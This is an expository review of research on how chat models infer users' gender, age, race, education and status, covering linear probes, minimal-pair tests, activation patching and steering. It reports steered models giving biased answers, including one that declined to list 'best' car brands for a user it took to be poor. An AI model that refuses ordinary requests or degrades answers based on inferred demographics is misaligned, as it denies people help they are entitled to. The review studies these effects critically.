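*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) gives the best evidence that probes can read more than a message's wording. It studies warmth and competence, two judgements that psychologists use to describe how people see each other. Warmth is how well-intentioned someone seems, and competence is how able they seem to act on their intentions. Three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, each wrote about 275,000 messages as if from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Deas and McKeown then trained linear probes on each model's activations to predict whether the traits were warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

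At their best layers, the probes reached F1 scores of 75 to 90 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. At most layers they beat a bag-of-words classifier, an appropriate baseline that counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order.

The baseline was much weaker than Garg's. Deas and McKeown removed capital letters and punctuation, kept at most 10,000 different words, and used neither word pairs nor character strings. One message from a supposedly unintelligent user begins "hey i dont no alot bout computors". A bag-of-words baseline treats "computors" as a rare word unrelated to any other misspelling, and may leave it out altogether. The researchers acknowledge that differences in competence often lie in style, which such a baseline captures poorly. Their result shows that the activations contain more than simple word counts, but the extra information could be spelling and tone rather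 than a judgement of the user. Testing a baseline with character strings on the same messages would help to decide between these.

The data also have the same weakness as the Harvard conversations, because a prompt told each model which traits to express. Human readers could generally recognize those traits. When four annotators compared pairs of messages, their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the assigned traits.

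Deas and McKeown went further than most by applying their probes to 2,000 opening messages from real users. In all three models, messages that the probes rated as warm or competent tended to get answers that a much larger model judged to be better, even after controlling for message and answer length. For Llama-3.2-1B, the odds of a better rating were about 2.9 times as high at the highest warmth score as at the lowest. Answers also contained more hedging when the competence score was low.

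This links the probes' readings to the models' behaviour, but only as a correlation. A confused message is harder to answer well, regardless of how the model represents its author. The differences also look small without the regression. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.72 hedging terms in its answers to users the probe classed as less competent and 0.62 in its answers to the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

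The probes also gave lower competence scores to texts in African American Language than to versions of the same texts in White Mainstream English. Deas and McKeown interpret this as the models forming a negative impression, consistent with earlier findings of dialect bias. That is plausible, but the low-competence messages in the training data contained more informal words such as "gonna", so the probes had learned to associate informality with low competence. They could give the same scores even if the models formed no such impression.

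### Whether steering can settle it

When Chen and colleagues moved the chatbot's activations along the control probes' directions, its answers usually changed to suit the new attribute. At least some of the information the probes detect can therefore affect the answers. A comparison with a wording baseline could not show this.

It is still unclear what the direction means, because it came from the same cued conversations. Suppose the simulated users with low socioeconomic status often talk about saving money. The direction that separates their conversations from those of richer users might then encode "this user is poor", "this conversation is about saving money", or a mixture. Adding it to the activations would make cheaper hotels more likely in all three cases, so a network that has no user model and just tends to stay on the subject could pass the test.

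The choice of questions can make this worse. One of the Harvard questions asked how to style the user's hair for a formal event. If pushing the network towards "female" produces advice about updos, the network may have changed its estimate of the user, or it may have become more likely to write about women's hair. Both explanations predict the same answer, so a judge who is only asked which answer suits a woman can't tell them apart.

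Questions about someone other than the user could help show whether a direction in the network represents the user or only the wording. Suppose a user asks for a book for a ten-year-old nephew, and researchers steer the network towards "older adult". If the direction represents the user's age, the network should still recommend a children's book, perhaps an older classic. If it represents talk about old age, the recommendation may shift towards books about retirement and grandparents. Researchers could also learn one steering vector from plain statements of age and another from quite different clues, then check whether the two have the same effect. Shared vocabulary would not easily explain a match.

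## How the estimate forms and what moves it

A probe produces a reading after a user's first message, because a weighted sum of activations always has some value, but that reading may be wrong. In the Harvard user study, average accuracy reached 78% only after six turns of conversation, and the probes were more accurate for men than for women.

### Accuracy over a conversation

Chen and colleagues asked their 19 participants to get the chatbot's advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The dashboard showed every attribute as "unknown" before the conversation began and then updated its estimates turn by turn. Averaged over all turns and over age, gender and education, the estimates matched men's self-reports 70.4% of the time and women's 58.6% of the time. Weighting each of the eight men and 11 women equally gives an overall average of about 64%, well below the 78% at the sixth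 turn.

Accuracy for men rose steadily, while accuracy for women improved little. Chen and colleagues looked through the women's conversations for an explanation. Six women had conversations longer than four turns, and the probes misclassified three of them. One asked for camping ideas and another told the chatbot "I don't own any dresses". The probes classified both as men with only some schooling, though everyone in the study had a college degree. The estimate for the third woman changed to male after she mentioned enjoying outdoor activities.

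Chen and colleagues caution that the gap may not be statistically significant. Sixteen of the participants were students or researchers, and most came from science or technology, so the study is weak evidence about typical users. The rise in accuracy is also less certain than it looks, because five of the 11 women had four turns or fewer and can't have contributed to the figure for the sixth turn. If the people who talked longest were also the easiest to read, part of the rise came from the change in who was being measured.

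Still, there is no conflict between an early reading and a late correct one. As a rough approximation, we can treat the probe's weighted sum z as a starting value plus the evidence from each message:

z ≈ starting value + evidence from message 1 + … + evidence from message n

Suppose a gender probe starts with log-odds of z = 2 in favour of male, and each message from a woman lowers z by 0.5. The network doesn't literally add up messages this way, but the example shows how the starting value affects the reading. The probability of male is 0.82 after one message, 0.50 after four and 0.27 after six. The display shows a gender throughout, but it shows the right one only from the fifth message. If each message from a man raises z by 0.5, the display is right about him from the start. The early readings mostly reflect the starting value, which is the same for everybody.

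A reading that was wrong about the user could still accurately reflect the chatbot's estimate of them. One man noticed that the display listed him as a woman and that the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the person but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour. The 78% figure therefore reflects both the probe's errors and the language model's, and the study can't separate them.

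More conversation doesn't always improve the estimate. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues used neutral conversations of six rounds. Right after the introduction, Gemma 2 9B gave the user's stated gender the lowest surprisal in every conversation, but by the end it did so in only 69%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 90% to 77%. For stated socioeconomic status, it was still at least 99% at the end in all three models.

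In another set of conversations, the simulated user never mentioned a group but talked for six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people stereotypically associate with one. Gemma's probe classified the user as female in 36% of neutral conversations and 93% of those with female stereotypes. For Hispanic, the share rose from 0% to 89%. The shares rose less with Llama's probe, from almost 0% to 20% for female and from 0% to 54% for Hispanic. Stereotypes could even outweigh an identity that the user had stated, as the section on steering describes.

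These probes were trained only on introductions such as "I am a woman", so their training data had no examples linking clothing design to women. The link must come from the language model's activations. It may be an inference about the user, or the activations for "clothing design" may resemble those for "woman".

### Changing one feature at a time

Whole conversations differ in too many ways to show which words moved the estimate. *What gives you away*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more controlled experiment using minimal pairs, two versions of a message that differ in one feature. Its author wrote 48 neutral messages about topics such as travel, cooking, money and tech support, then edited them with help from Anthropic's Claude. Ten types of edit, including adding an emoji, using slang, changing the grammar and stating a personal attribute, produced 520 pairs.

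The author ran both versions of each pair through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and recorded how much the outputs of probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood changed. A "flip" means the probe's most likely category changed.

| Edit | Attribute | Change in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| One emoji | Gender | flips in 15% of relevant pairs, always from male to female |
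| One emoji | Socioeconomic status | flips in 25% |
| One emoji | Mood | flips in 50% |
| A budget or luxury word | Socioeconomic status | flips in 27% |
| More complex grammar | Education | moves up by around 17% |
| All lowercase, or no punctuation | Education | flips downwards in 7% |
| Typos | Education | flips in 8%, downwards with one exception |
| Contractions written out, or British spelling | All five | almost none |

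The last row shows that the probes don't react to just any change in the text. Country was not one of the attributes, and there's no obvious reason "colour" should indicate gender or wealth.

Emojis moved the gender reading more than any other edit, even an explicit statement about the user. They moved it by an average of 0.62 logits, about 18 times the 0.035 that random edits produced. (A logit is the weighted sum z before the probe converts it into a probability.) The author also gives each effect a z-score, which measures how clearly it stands out from the effects of random edits. For gender, emojis scored 23.4, explicit statements 14.2, emotional framing 11.8 and slang 8.9. For education, the strongest edits were complex grammar, at 7.2, and explicit statements, at 6.8.

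The probe reads activations at the end of the input, so an emoji at the end of a message might affect the estimate more because of its position. To test this, the author moved the emoji to the middle of the sentence. It kept 89% of its effect for gender and socioeconomic status, so position explains little of that effect.

Whether an edit flips the reading depends on where the message started as well as how far the edit moved it. Luxury words such as "five-star" flipped the reading in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. The author suggests that this asymmetry may come from the language model's training. Another possible explanation is that neutral messages sit closer to the boundary with a higher category than to the boundary with a lower one, so equal pushes up and down would produce more flips upward. The changes in logits would settle this, but the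 post reports only flips for these words, and for few pairs.

The author also demonstrated an effect on the answer, using one message in which a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji moved the gender reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards male, the extra emphasis disappeared. The emoji had moved the reading by about 4.2 logits, nearly seven times the average, so this message was unusually sensitive. The author warns against generalising from one example.

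### The male default

Every emoji flip went from male to female partly because there was little opportunity for the reverse. The gender probe read a typical neutral question as male with a probability of 0.94. In logits this is

z = ln(0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 2.75,

or odds of about 16 to 1. An average emoji, if it moves the reading towards female by 0.62, brings z down to 2.13 and the probability to 0.89. The display would still show "male". Only messages that start unusually close to zero, or react unusually strongly, can flip.

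The same starting value explains the strangest result in the post, that "as a mum of three" reads as only 50% female.

| Phrase | Logit | Probability of male | Movement from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 2.75 | 0.94 | |
| "As a dad of three" | 5.5 | 0.996 | +2.75 |
| "As a mum of three" | 0 | 0.5 | −2.75 |

The two phrases move the reading equally far in opposite directions, but they change the probability that the user is a man by different amounts. "Dad" increases it by less than 0.06, because it was already near 1, while "mum" reduces it by 0.44. Since "mum" only cancels the starting value, the probe needs further evidence to read a woman correctly, although it reads a man correctly without any.

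A similar default in the Harvard dashboard would produce a gap between men and women, especially early in a conversation. The default wouldn't have to be extreme, because the gap of 11.8 percentage points is in an average over three attributes, and a difference of about 35 points on gender alone would account for it. But this is only a possible explanation, since the probes also made errors about women's education and the dashboard used a different language model.

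Readers of the post asked whether the default comes from the language model or the probe. A probe's constant b shifts all its readings by the same amount, so a badly placed constant could make every neutral message look male. The author replied that the probe was trained on equal numbers of men and women and was 94% accurate. This doesn't answer the objection, because equal numbers ensure that the boundary falls somewhere sensible between messages from simulated men and simulated women, but don't determine which side a message with no sign of gender falls on.

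The language model's direct answers are better evidence. When asked after one neutral message, it answered that the user was male 78% of the time. In another test, the probe classified the user as male 85% of the time. So the model seems to lean towards male, and the probe may overestimate how strongly.

Defaults vary among other models. The table compares three models in the neutral conversations from *Reading Between the Prompts*, after six rounds in which the user has said nothing about gender. The figures are based on answers to indirect questions, such as which pronouns the model would use for the user, and count only answers that mention one gender.

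| Model | Probe reads female / male | Lowest surprisal female / male | Answers mention female / male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 36% / 61% | 76% / 25% | 20% / 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 18% / 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% / 2% | 16% / 85% | 9% / 21% |

On neutral messages, Gemma's probe leans male but its surprisal leans female. Llama's probe almost never predicts either gender, because Neplenbroek and colleagues gave it a "no information" option, yet "female" is always the word with the lowest surprisal. Only OLMo leans male on all three measures. The neutral messages were about food, drinks and hobbies, and these subjects may have skewed the results. Even so, the models differ too much to say that chat models in general infer a male user from a neutral message. Holmov and colleagues later used a different method, reading the default user from user vectors.

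Some single phrases gave odd results. "My husband and I" read as male at 0.97, slightly more than "My wife and I" at 0.95, while "I have a husband" read as female. The author thinks these models tend to assign the user the gender of anyone the user mentions. In "my husband and I", the male word would then compete with the inference that someone with a husband is probably a woman. If that is right, the probe is partly detecting male and female words, regardless of whom they refer to. But these are readings of individual phrases, and small differences between them may mean nothing.

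### Following a cue through the layers

*What gives you away* also uses activation patching to test where in the network the information from an edit travels. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a network into another and measuring what changes.

Take a plain question and the same question with an emoji at the end. The researcher runs both and saves the activations of the plain version. The emoji version then runs again, but at one chosen layer the researcher overwrites the activations of the tokens that both versions share with the saved ones. The emoji's own activations stay as they are. The remaining layers continue from this mixture, and the probe reads the result. The share of the emoji's effect that survives is

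r = (z_patched − z_plain) / (z_emoji − z_plain).

For instance, suppose the probe gives 2.8 for the plain version and 0.8 for the emoji version. If overwriting the shared tokens at layer 2 gives 0.9, then r = (−1.9)/(−2.0) = 0.95. Almost the whole effect remains, so the information must still be in the emoji's own activations. If overwriting them at layer 20 gives 2.6, then r = 0.1. By that layer the information has moved into the shared tokens, so overwriting them erases it. Attention can use only earlier tokens, so an emoji at the end of a message can affect only the tokens that the chat format adds after it, where the reply begins.

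The author did this at every layer for the ten pairs with the largest movements in each category. In the early layers, the effect depended on the edited words. It then spread to the shared tokens and then to the last token, where the probe reads it. The typical crossing point was around layer 16 of the model's 28 for emojis and explicit statements, and around layer 6 for contractions and other changes in formality.

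One interpretation is that the network processes an emoji or a personal statement for longer before passing on what it implies about the user, which would be consistent with inference rather than simple copying of the wording. But contractions hardly moved the probes, so their r is a ratio of two small numbers, and the layer 6 result may be little more than noise. The experiment also traces the information only as far as a probe. Testing whether it reaches the answer would require measuring how patching changes the probabilities of the next words.

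### Replication on three other models

The author retrained the probes on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B and repeated all 520 pairs. Ten types of edit and five attributes give each model 50 effects, which the author ranked by size and compared with the original model's ranking. The rank correlations were 0.91 for Gemma, 0.88 for Llama and 0.92 for OLMo, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. In all 31 cases where the author compared directions, the edit also moved the reading the same way in all three models.

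The sizes of the effects differed a good deal between models. The z-score for the effect of an emoji on gender was 22.4 for Gemma, close to the original 23.4, but 9.9 for Llama and 9.4 for OLMo. For the effect of complex grammar on education, the scores ranged from 5.8 to 15.0. The finding that emojis suggest a woman is therefore more robust than any particular percentage of flips.

The agreement is weaker evidence about the language models than it may seem. The probes follow the Harvard design, and if the author trained all four sets on the same role-played conversations, they could all have learned the habits of the models that wrote those conversations. If GPT-3.5 tends to give simulated women emojis, any probe trained on its conversations will treat an emoji as a sign of a woman. This is a serious possibility, because Garg found that wording alone predicts the labels in those conversations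 about as well as probes do. Counting the emojis used by simulated men and women in the released data would be an easy check. A better one would be to repeat the pairs with probes trained on plain statements such as "I am a woman".

The post is informal research by one person, who tested the original probes on handwritten conversations with known answers but reports no accuracy on messages from real people. In separate work, the author found that the mood probe only partly distinguishes the user's emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation. The probe's large response to emojis is therefore poor evidence that the network represents the user's mood.

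### Different cues for the same attribute

If a network has a single estimate of the user's gender, it should respond to a woman in much the same way whether the evidence is her name, a direct statement or the style of her earlier messages. Each kind of evidence would move the same estimate, though perhaps by different amounts.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race. Four put a name or an explicit statement in either the user's message or the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The other two used earlier conversations, either by real people or by language models playing people. Seven models gave about 10.5 million answers to 1,666 questions, which included requests for medical and salary advice, medical claims to check, and Reddit stories that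 asked the model to judge whether the writer was at fault.

The correlations between cues, which range from 0.91 to 0.96, are weak evidence that the cues are almost interchangeable, because they compare answers to the same questions. If every model answers "yes" to a question about chest pain and "no" to one about a paper cut, the answers will correlate strongly even if the cues have no effect on them.

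The differences between demographic groups are much less consistent across cues. The eight types of task and three attributes gave 24 comparisons for each cue. The models treated groups significantly differently in only 1 of the 24 when the cue was a name in the system prompt, but in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message. Conversations by real people, the most natural cue, gave significant differences in 9, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only 2 of those. The direction of the difference sometimes changed too. In the Reddit task, earlier conversations often led to higher accuracy for Black users than for white users, while explicit statements had the opposite effect.

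Weeber and colleagues suggest that models do not connect a user's name or earlier messages to their internal representations of explicit descriptions. This is a hypothesis, since they measured only the models' answers and not their activations. They also offer another explanation for the strong effect of explicit statements. Someone who writes "I am 60 years old" before asking about a salary seems to want the model to consider their age. The model may then give age more weight, even if its estimate of the user's age is no better than it would be from other clues.

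In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with the correlations by subtracting the answer each model gives without any cue, which leaves the change that the cue caused. They tested advice on health, salaries and the law from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Changes caused by different cues for the same racial group had an average correlation of about 0.66, compared with about 0.98 for changes caused by the same cue for Black and white users. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the group it was meant to indicate.

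One reason is that the models could infer little about race from many of the cues. When the researchers asked them to classify the user as Black, white or unknown, the models reliably recognised only explicit statements. The table shows how often each model classified a user as Black when the cue indicated a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
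| African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | about 0% |

Without any cue, Llama and OLMo classified nearly every user as white, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown". A model can therefore default to a particular kind of person or to no assumption at all, at least in its stated answers.

The models' classifications predicted their advice better than the race the researchers had tried to convey did. When GPT-5.2 classified a user as Black rather than white, its salary recommendation was $1,239 higher on average, after the researchers accounted for the intended race and the readability of the prompt. The intended race made a difference of only $238, which was not statistically significant. We would expect this if the advice depends on the model's belief rather than the true attribute,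 but the evidence is only correlational.

Such beliefs do not explain every effect. OLMo never classified a user as Black because of dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that a cue's linguistic form can affect the answer even when their question detects no inference about race. Prompt readability, which differs between the cues, also predicted the answers in every combination of model and task.

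This makes the emoji result harder to interpret. In the minimal pairs, an emoji shifted the gender probe's reading more than an explicit statement did, while in the experiments on answers, explicit statements had by far the most consistent effects. Those experiments did not include emojis, so the results don't contradict each other. But if an emoji turns out to change the probe's reading a lot and the advice very little, the probe is probably responding to a writing style it learned to associate with women. Testing the same cues on both the probes and the advice questions would show whether the readings and the advice change together.

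## How steering the estimate changes the answers

When Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat-13B with their probes, its answers to 120 test questions usually changed to suit the new attribute. Other researchers have since used steering to correct a mistaken estimate or to remove its influence, with mixed results.

### The Harvard intervention

Chen and colleagues steered by adding eight times a probe's weights to the residual stream. To steer towards "female", they used the weights of the probe for female users. They did this only at the last token of the input, in layers 20 to 29 of the network's 40. The residual stream carries each addition forward to later layers, so the ten additions accumulate. Each token the chatbot writes becomes the last token when it predicts the next one, so they repeated the process until the answer was complete. They chose the layers and the multiplier by trying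 a few questions that they left out of the test.

The test had 30 questions for each attribute, such as "What should I wear on a first date?" The chatbot answered each question twice, steered towards a different value each time. The pairs of values were older adult and adolescent, female and male, college and some schooling, and high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then received the two answers in random order and picked the one more targeted to, say, a female user. The intervention counted as a success if GPT-4 matched the answers to the values correctly.

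| Attribute | Control probes | Reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 (30 of 30) | 0.90 (27 of 30) |
| Gender | 0.93 (28 of 30) | 0.80 (24 of 30) |
| Education | 1.00 (30 of 30) | 0.87 (26 of 30) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 (29 of 30) | 0.93 (28 of 30) |

If steering had no effect, GPT-4 would be right about half the time. Its lowest score was 24 out of 30, and a score at least that high would occur by luck only about once in 1,400 attempts.

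The control probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions and the reading probes on 105, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The control probes did better on all four attributes, but their advantage on any single attribute is less certain. For gender, the 95% intervals for the success rate overlap, at about 0.79 to 0.98 for the control probes and 0.63 to 0.91 for the reading probes. Part of the overall gap may come from the settings, since the researchers seem to have chosen the layers and strength for the control probes and then pushed the same distance along the reading probes' directions.

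### Why the better readers steer less well

The reading probes were more accurate on the held-out conversations, and they also did better on text by real people. When Chen and colleagues gave the chatbot comments by 3,044 Reddit users, the reading probe for gender had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women.)

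A more accurate probe can be worse for steering. Suppose a network has two activations, and conversations with older adults are higher than the rest by 4 on the first and by 1 on the second. If the first also varies widely for unrelated reasons, while the second hardly varies within each group, an accurate probe will rely almost entirely on the second. Steering along the probe's weights by a distance of 4 moves a typical younger user's activations from (0, 0) to about (0, 4). Real older adults' activations are near (4, 1), so the later layers receive a combination that never occurs in ordinary use. The probe's output changes a great deal, but the effect on the answer is hard to predict.

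Chen and colleagues found signs of this in layer 26. When they moved the model's activations for other users along the reading probe's direction for older adults, the activations left the range that real conversations produce. Moving them a suitable distance along the control probe's direction kept them within that range.

They also suggest that the control probes benefited from more varied training, because users' requests differ between conversations, while the sentence added for the reading probes always sets the same task. If this explanation is right, training control probes on conversations that all contain the same request should shrink their advantage.

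### What a success does and doesn't show

Chen and colleagues chose questions whose answers might depend on the user attribute being steered. That makes sense for testing whether steering works at all, but it means the success rates don't measure how often a user's attributes affect ordinary answers. Some of the questions also already imply something about the user, such as a request for tips for "staying independent as I age" and a question about the best practices for shaving facial hair.

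GPT-4's task was also fairly easy. It compared the two steered answers with each other, not with an unsteered one. If steering towards "female" produced advice about dresses and steering towards "male" changed nothing, GPT-4 could still match both answers to the right gender. Tone alone might also be enough, since a greeting such as "Hey there!" suggests an adolescent user regardless of the advice that follows.

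Chen and colleagues report no test with random directions. This omission matters less for the success rates than for side effects. Random pushes would give GPT-4 no consistent reason to match an answer to one value rather than the other, so it would be right about half the time on average. But if steering makes an answer shorter or introduces a false statement, a random push of the same size might do the same by disturbing the network.

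The best-known result of the experiment is open to this doubt. When a user who said they lived in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii, the unsteered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When Chen and colleagues steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights, though its earlier answer shows it had evidently learned about them. An estimate that the user wants the cheapest route might explain why the chatbot would leave out direct flights, but not why it would deny that they exist. Steering the chatbot in random directions on the same question would show how easily the false claim appears.

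### How the answers changed

Most of the published changes are smaller. When the user asked where to shop for clothes, steering towards low status produced a list that included Walmart and thrift stores, while steering towards high status produced sellers of second-hand designer clothes. For outdoor activities, the chatbot suggested rock climbing and camping when steered towards an adolescent user, and picnics and bird watching when steered towards an older adult.

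The chatbot was also sometimes less helpful to the low-status user. When asked for three car brands, it listed Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi for the high-status user. For the low-status user, it replied that listing the "best" brands would be inappropriate and gave tips on budgets and reliability instead.

Steering towards "some schooling" made explanations simpler but could also make them worse. When asked about the central dogma of molecular biology (cells use DNA to make RNA and RNA to make proteins), the chatbot compared DNA to a special book and RNA to a delivery boy. It then wrongly said that a new cell uses the message to copy itself and that the copy is a protein. The answer for the college-educated user gave the correct sequence. GPT-4 judged only whether an answer suited the user, so a mistake like this would not count against the intervention.

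The simple explanations also contain many emojis, and the one about supply and demand mentions toys and kids. The category "some schooling" included elementary school, so the direction probably mixes a lack of education with childhood. A chatbot steered this way might talk to an adult who left school early as if they were a child.

The control probes changed the chatbot's whole manner more consistently than the reading probes. When steered toward high status with the reading probe, the chatbot recommended luxury cars but kept its usual greeting, whereas with the control probe it opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" As Chen and colleagues increased the steering strength N toward high status, the chatbot suggested more expensive cars and more expensive apartments in New York. This is some evidence that the direction works like a scale.

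### Steering by the user

The TalkTuner dashboard let people try the intervention during their own conversations. They could click an arrow to pin an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot answered again with the new setting. All 19 participants in the Harvard study used a version with these controls for one of their three tasks.

One man asked for an itinerary for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When he set the chatbot's estimate of his socioeconomic status to low, it planned only eight days. Chen and colleagues had not expected this kind of bias. Changing the estimate affected how well the chatbot followed his instructions as well as what it recommended.

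Others noticed changes in how much the chatbot told them. One said the answer became much shorter after a change to education or socioeconomic status. Three found answers were longer and more detailed when they set their gender to male. A woman who got better answers with her gender set to male said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it" when the chatbot treated her as a woman.

These observations can reveal effects that nobody thought to test, but they can't show how common the effects are. Participants knew which setting they had changed, and each saw only a few answers. Chen and colleagues published all 120 pairs of answers from their experiment, so counting the words in the 30 gender pairs would be a simple check on the claim about length.

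Participants did not always object to stereotyped answers. The man who went to the Maldives had earlier received suggestions for dresses. He complained that the chatbot had used the wrong stereotype, and he would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men. On average, participants rated their wish to use the controls in future at 6.00 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Some participants asked for the dashboard to include ethnicity and non-binary gender. Weaver describes a later version that includes race, with sliders that move as the chatbot's assumptions change. Wattenberg told her that the same system gives "diametrically opposed answers depending solely on who the user is". The Hawaii case fits that description, but most of the published pairs differ in tone and emphasis. When Wattenberg and Viégas showed the dashboard at a workshop in 2025, some attendees objected that certain probes reflect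 stereotypes more than insight.

### Steering back to what the user said

An obvious use for steering is to correct a mistaken estimate of the user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this with users who state their identity and then discuss topics people associate with a different group. For instance, a user says he is a man and then spends six rounds discussing clothing design and other stereotypically female interests.

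Without steering, the probes sometimes predicted the stereotyped group instead of the one the user had stated. Llama's probe classified women as men in 39% of conversations about stereotypically male subjects, compared with 0.4% of neutral conversations. Gemma was affected across more groups. Its probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for non-binary users, white users, and any users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests.

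The models almost never named the wrong gender when the user asked "What is my gender?" But when the question was indirect, such as a request for a story about the user's favourite hobby, between 8% and 26% of Gemma's answers mentioned only the stereotyped gender, depending on the combination of genders.

To correct this, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered each model towards the user's stated group. They used the Harvard method with their own probes, which they trained on introductions such as "I am a woman". The table shows how often answers to indirect questions mentioned only the stated gender, before and after steering.

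| Stated gender | Stereotypes | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | male | 41% → 69% | 54% → 87% | 26% → 92% |
| Male | female | 46% → 81% | 63% → 66% | 32% → 83% |
| Non-binary | female | 32% → 76% | 69% → 62% | 60% → 76% |
| Non-binary | male | 27% → 73% | 69% → 62% | 61% → 72% |

Steering helped in most cases, often by a lot. The exception is non-binary users with Llama, for whom it made the answers slightly worse. The surprisal results are also weak for these users. Neplenbroek and colleagues write that after steering, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, but their detailed results show only 53% and 55% for non-binary users with Llama.

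These results partly answer the objection that a steering vector only carries the vocabulary of the conversations it came from. The introductions mentioned no hobbies or foods, so they could not have linked either to gender, yet the vector still changed stories and recommendations. However, the researchers measured this by counting words that name a group, and a vector derived from "I am a woman" might just make words such as "woman" and "she" more likely. Checking whether the model recommended different things would be a stricter test.

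Mentioning the user's gender more often is also not always an improvement. After steering, OLMo mentioned the user's gender in 92% of its answers to women, which may be more often than they would like. Repeating the user's introduction just before the question would be a simple alternative, and comparing the two methods would show what steering adds.

The strength has to be chosen carefully because steering too strongly can make the text incoherent. Neplenbroek and colleagues used N = 200 for Gemma, and at that strength it wrote a coherent story about a man called Michael working in his garden. At 500 it produced strange phrases such as "working son", and at a still higher strength it repeated the same few words. The value of 200 can't be compared directly with the Harvard value of 8 because the sizes of the probe weights and activations differ.

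### Steering towards no assumption

A chatbot could also avoid stereotypes by making no assumption about users who haven't said who they are. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried steering the models towards the probes' "no information" class, but this mostly failed. After conversations with Hispanic stereotypes, for example, the share of Llama's indirect answers that mentioned only that group rose from 34% to 42%. With stereotypes about Black people, the share for OLMo rose from 33% to 44%.

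OLMo's surprisal results for socioeconomic status, which had only two options, "high" and "low", help explain the failure. When the stereotypes were about wealthy people, steering towards "no information" raised the share of conversations in which "high" was the more likely word from 85% to 98%. When they were about poor people, it lowered the share in which "low" was more likely from 77% to 44%. The vector therefore pushed OLMo towards "high" in both cases, whereas a neutral estimate would have moved it towards the middle.

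The training data may be responsible, because the "no information" probe learned to recognise introductions such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions." Adding its weights might cause the later layers to respond as if the user had not introduced themselves, without removing what the network has inferred from the rest of the conversation. Without a self-description from the user, the model might even rely more on stereotypes.

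### Removing a direction

Researchers can also try to remove the part of the activations that a cue has changed, instead of adding a vector for "no information". Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried this with film recommendations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user's messages contained cues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a cultural reference or a hobby. The other was the same except that neutral phrases replaced the cues. Both ended with a request for five films.

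For each pair, Yan and colleagues subtracted the activations of the neutral version from those of the version with cues, at the last token before the answer:

ΔA = A(with cues) − A(neutral)

They did this at the layers where activation patching had the largest effect on the next word. The length of ΔA measures how much the cues changed the network's state. In all five models, the recommended films tended to change more when ΔA was longer. For cues associated with Black users, the correlation between the length of ΔA and the change in the films' plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. The highest correlation in the study was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. Cues associated with white users did not significantly change any model's recommendations.

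We would expect some correlation of this kind in any case, because cues that leave the activations unchanged can't change the answer. A causal test has to intervene. Yan and colleagues averaged ΔA over many conversations to get a direction for each attribute, scaled it to a length of 1, and subtracted the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Here v·h is the position of the activations along the direction v. If v·h is 2, setting α to 1 moves the position to 0, which removes the direction exactly. Setting α to 5 moves it to 2 − 5 × 2 = −8, which reverses the direction and magnifies it. Many of the largest effects in the study come from α = 5, so they show what a strong push in the opposite direction does.

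The effects at α = 1 are smaller but easier to interpret. GPT-4o labelled each film by the group it was associated with. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction lowered the share of films with a racial label by 0.059 when the conversation had cues for race and age, and by 0.019 when it had cues for race and gender. That is about 0.3 and 0.1 fewer films in a list of five. Random pushes of the same size raised the share by 0.009 and 0.005. The Harvard experiment lacked this kind of control. The comparison supports a real but modest effect of the race direction itself.

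### Removal compared with an instruction

Yan and colleagues also compared removal with telling the model to ignore demographics. The table shows the change in the share of films labelled with the target attribute, so a negative number means fewer such films. Each removal result uses the strength that worked best in that case.

| Model | Cues in the conversation | Direction removed | Removal | Instruction |
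|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | race and gender | gender | −0.169 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | race and age | race | −0.130 | −0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | race and gender | race | −0.092 | −0.044 |
| Llama-3-8B | race and gender | race | −0.030 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3-8B | race and gender | gender | +0.014 | −0.076 |
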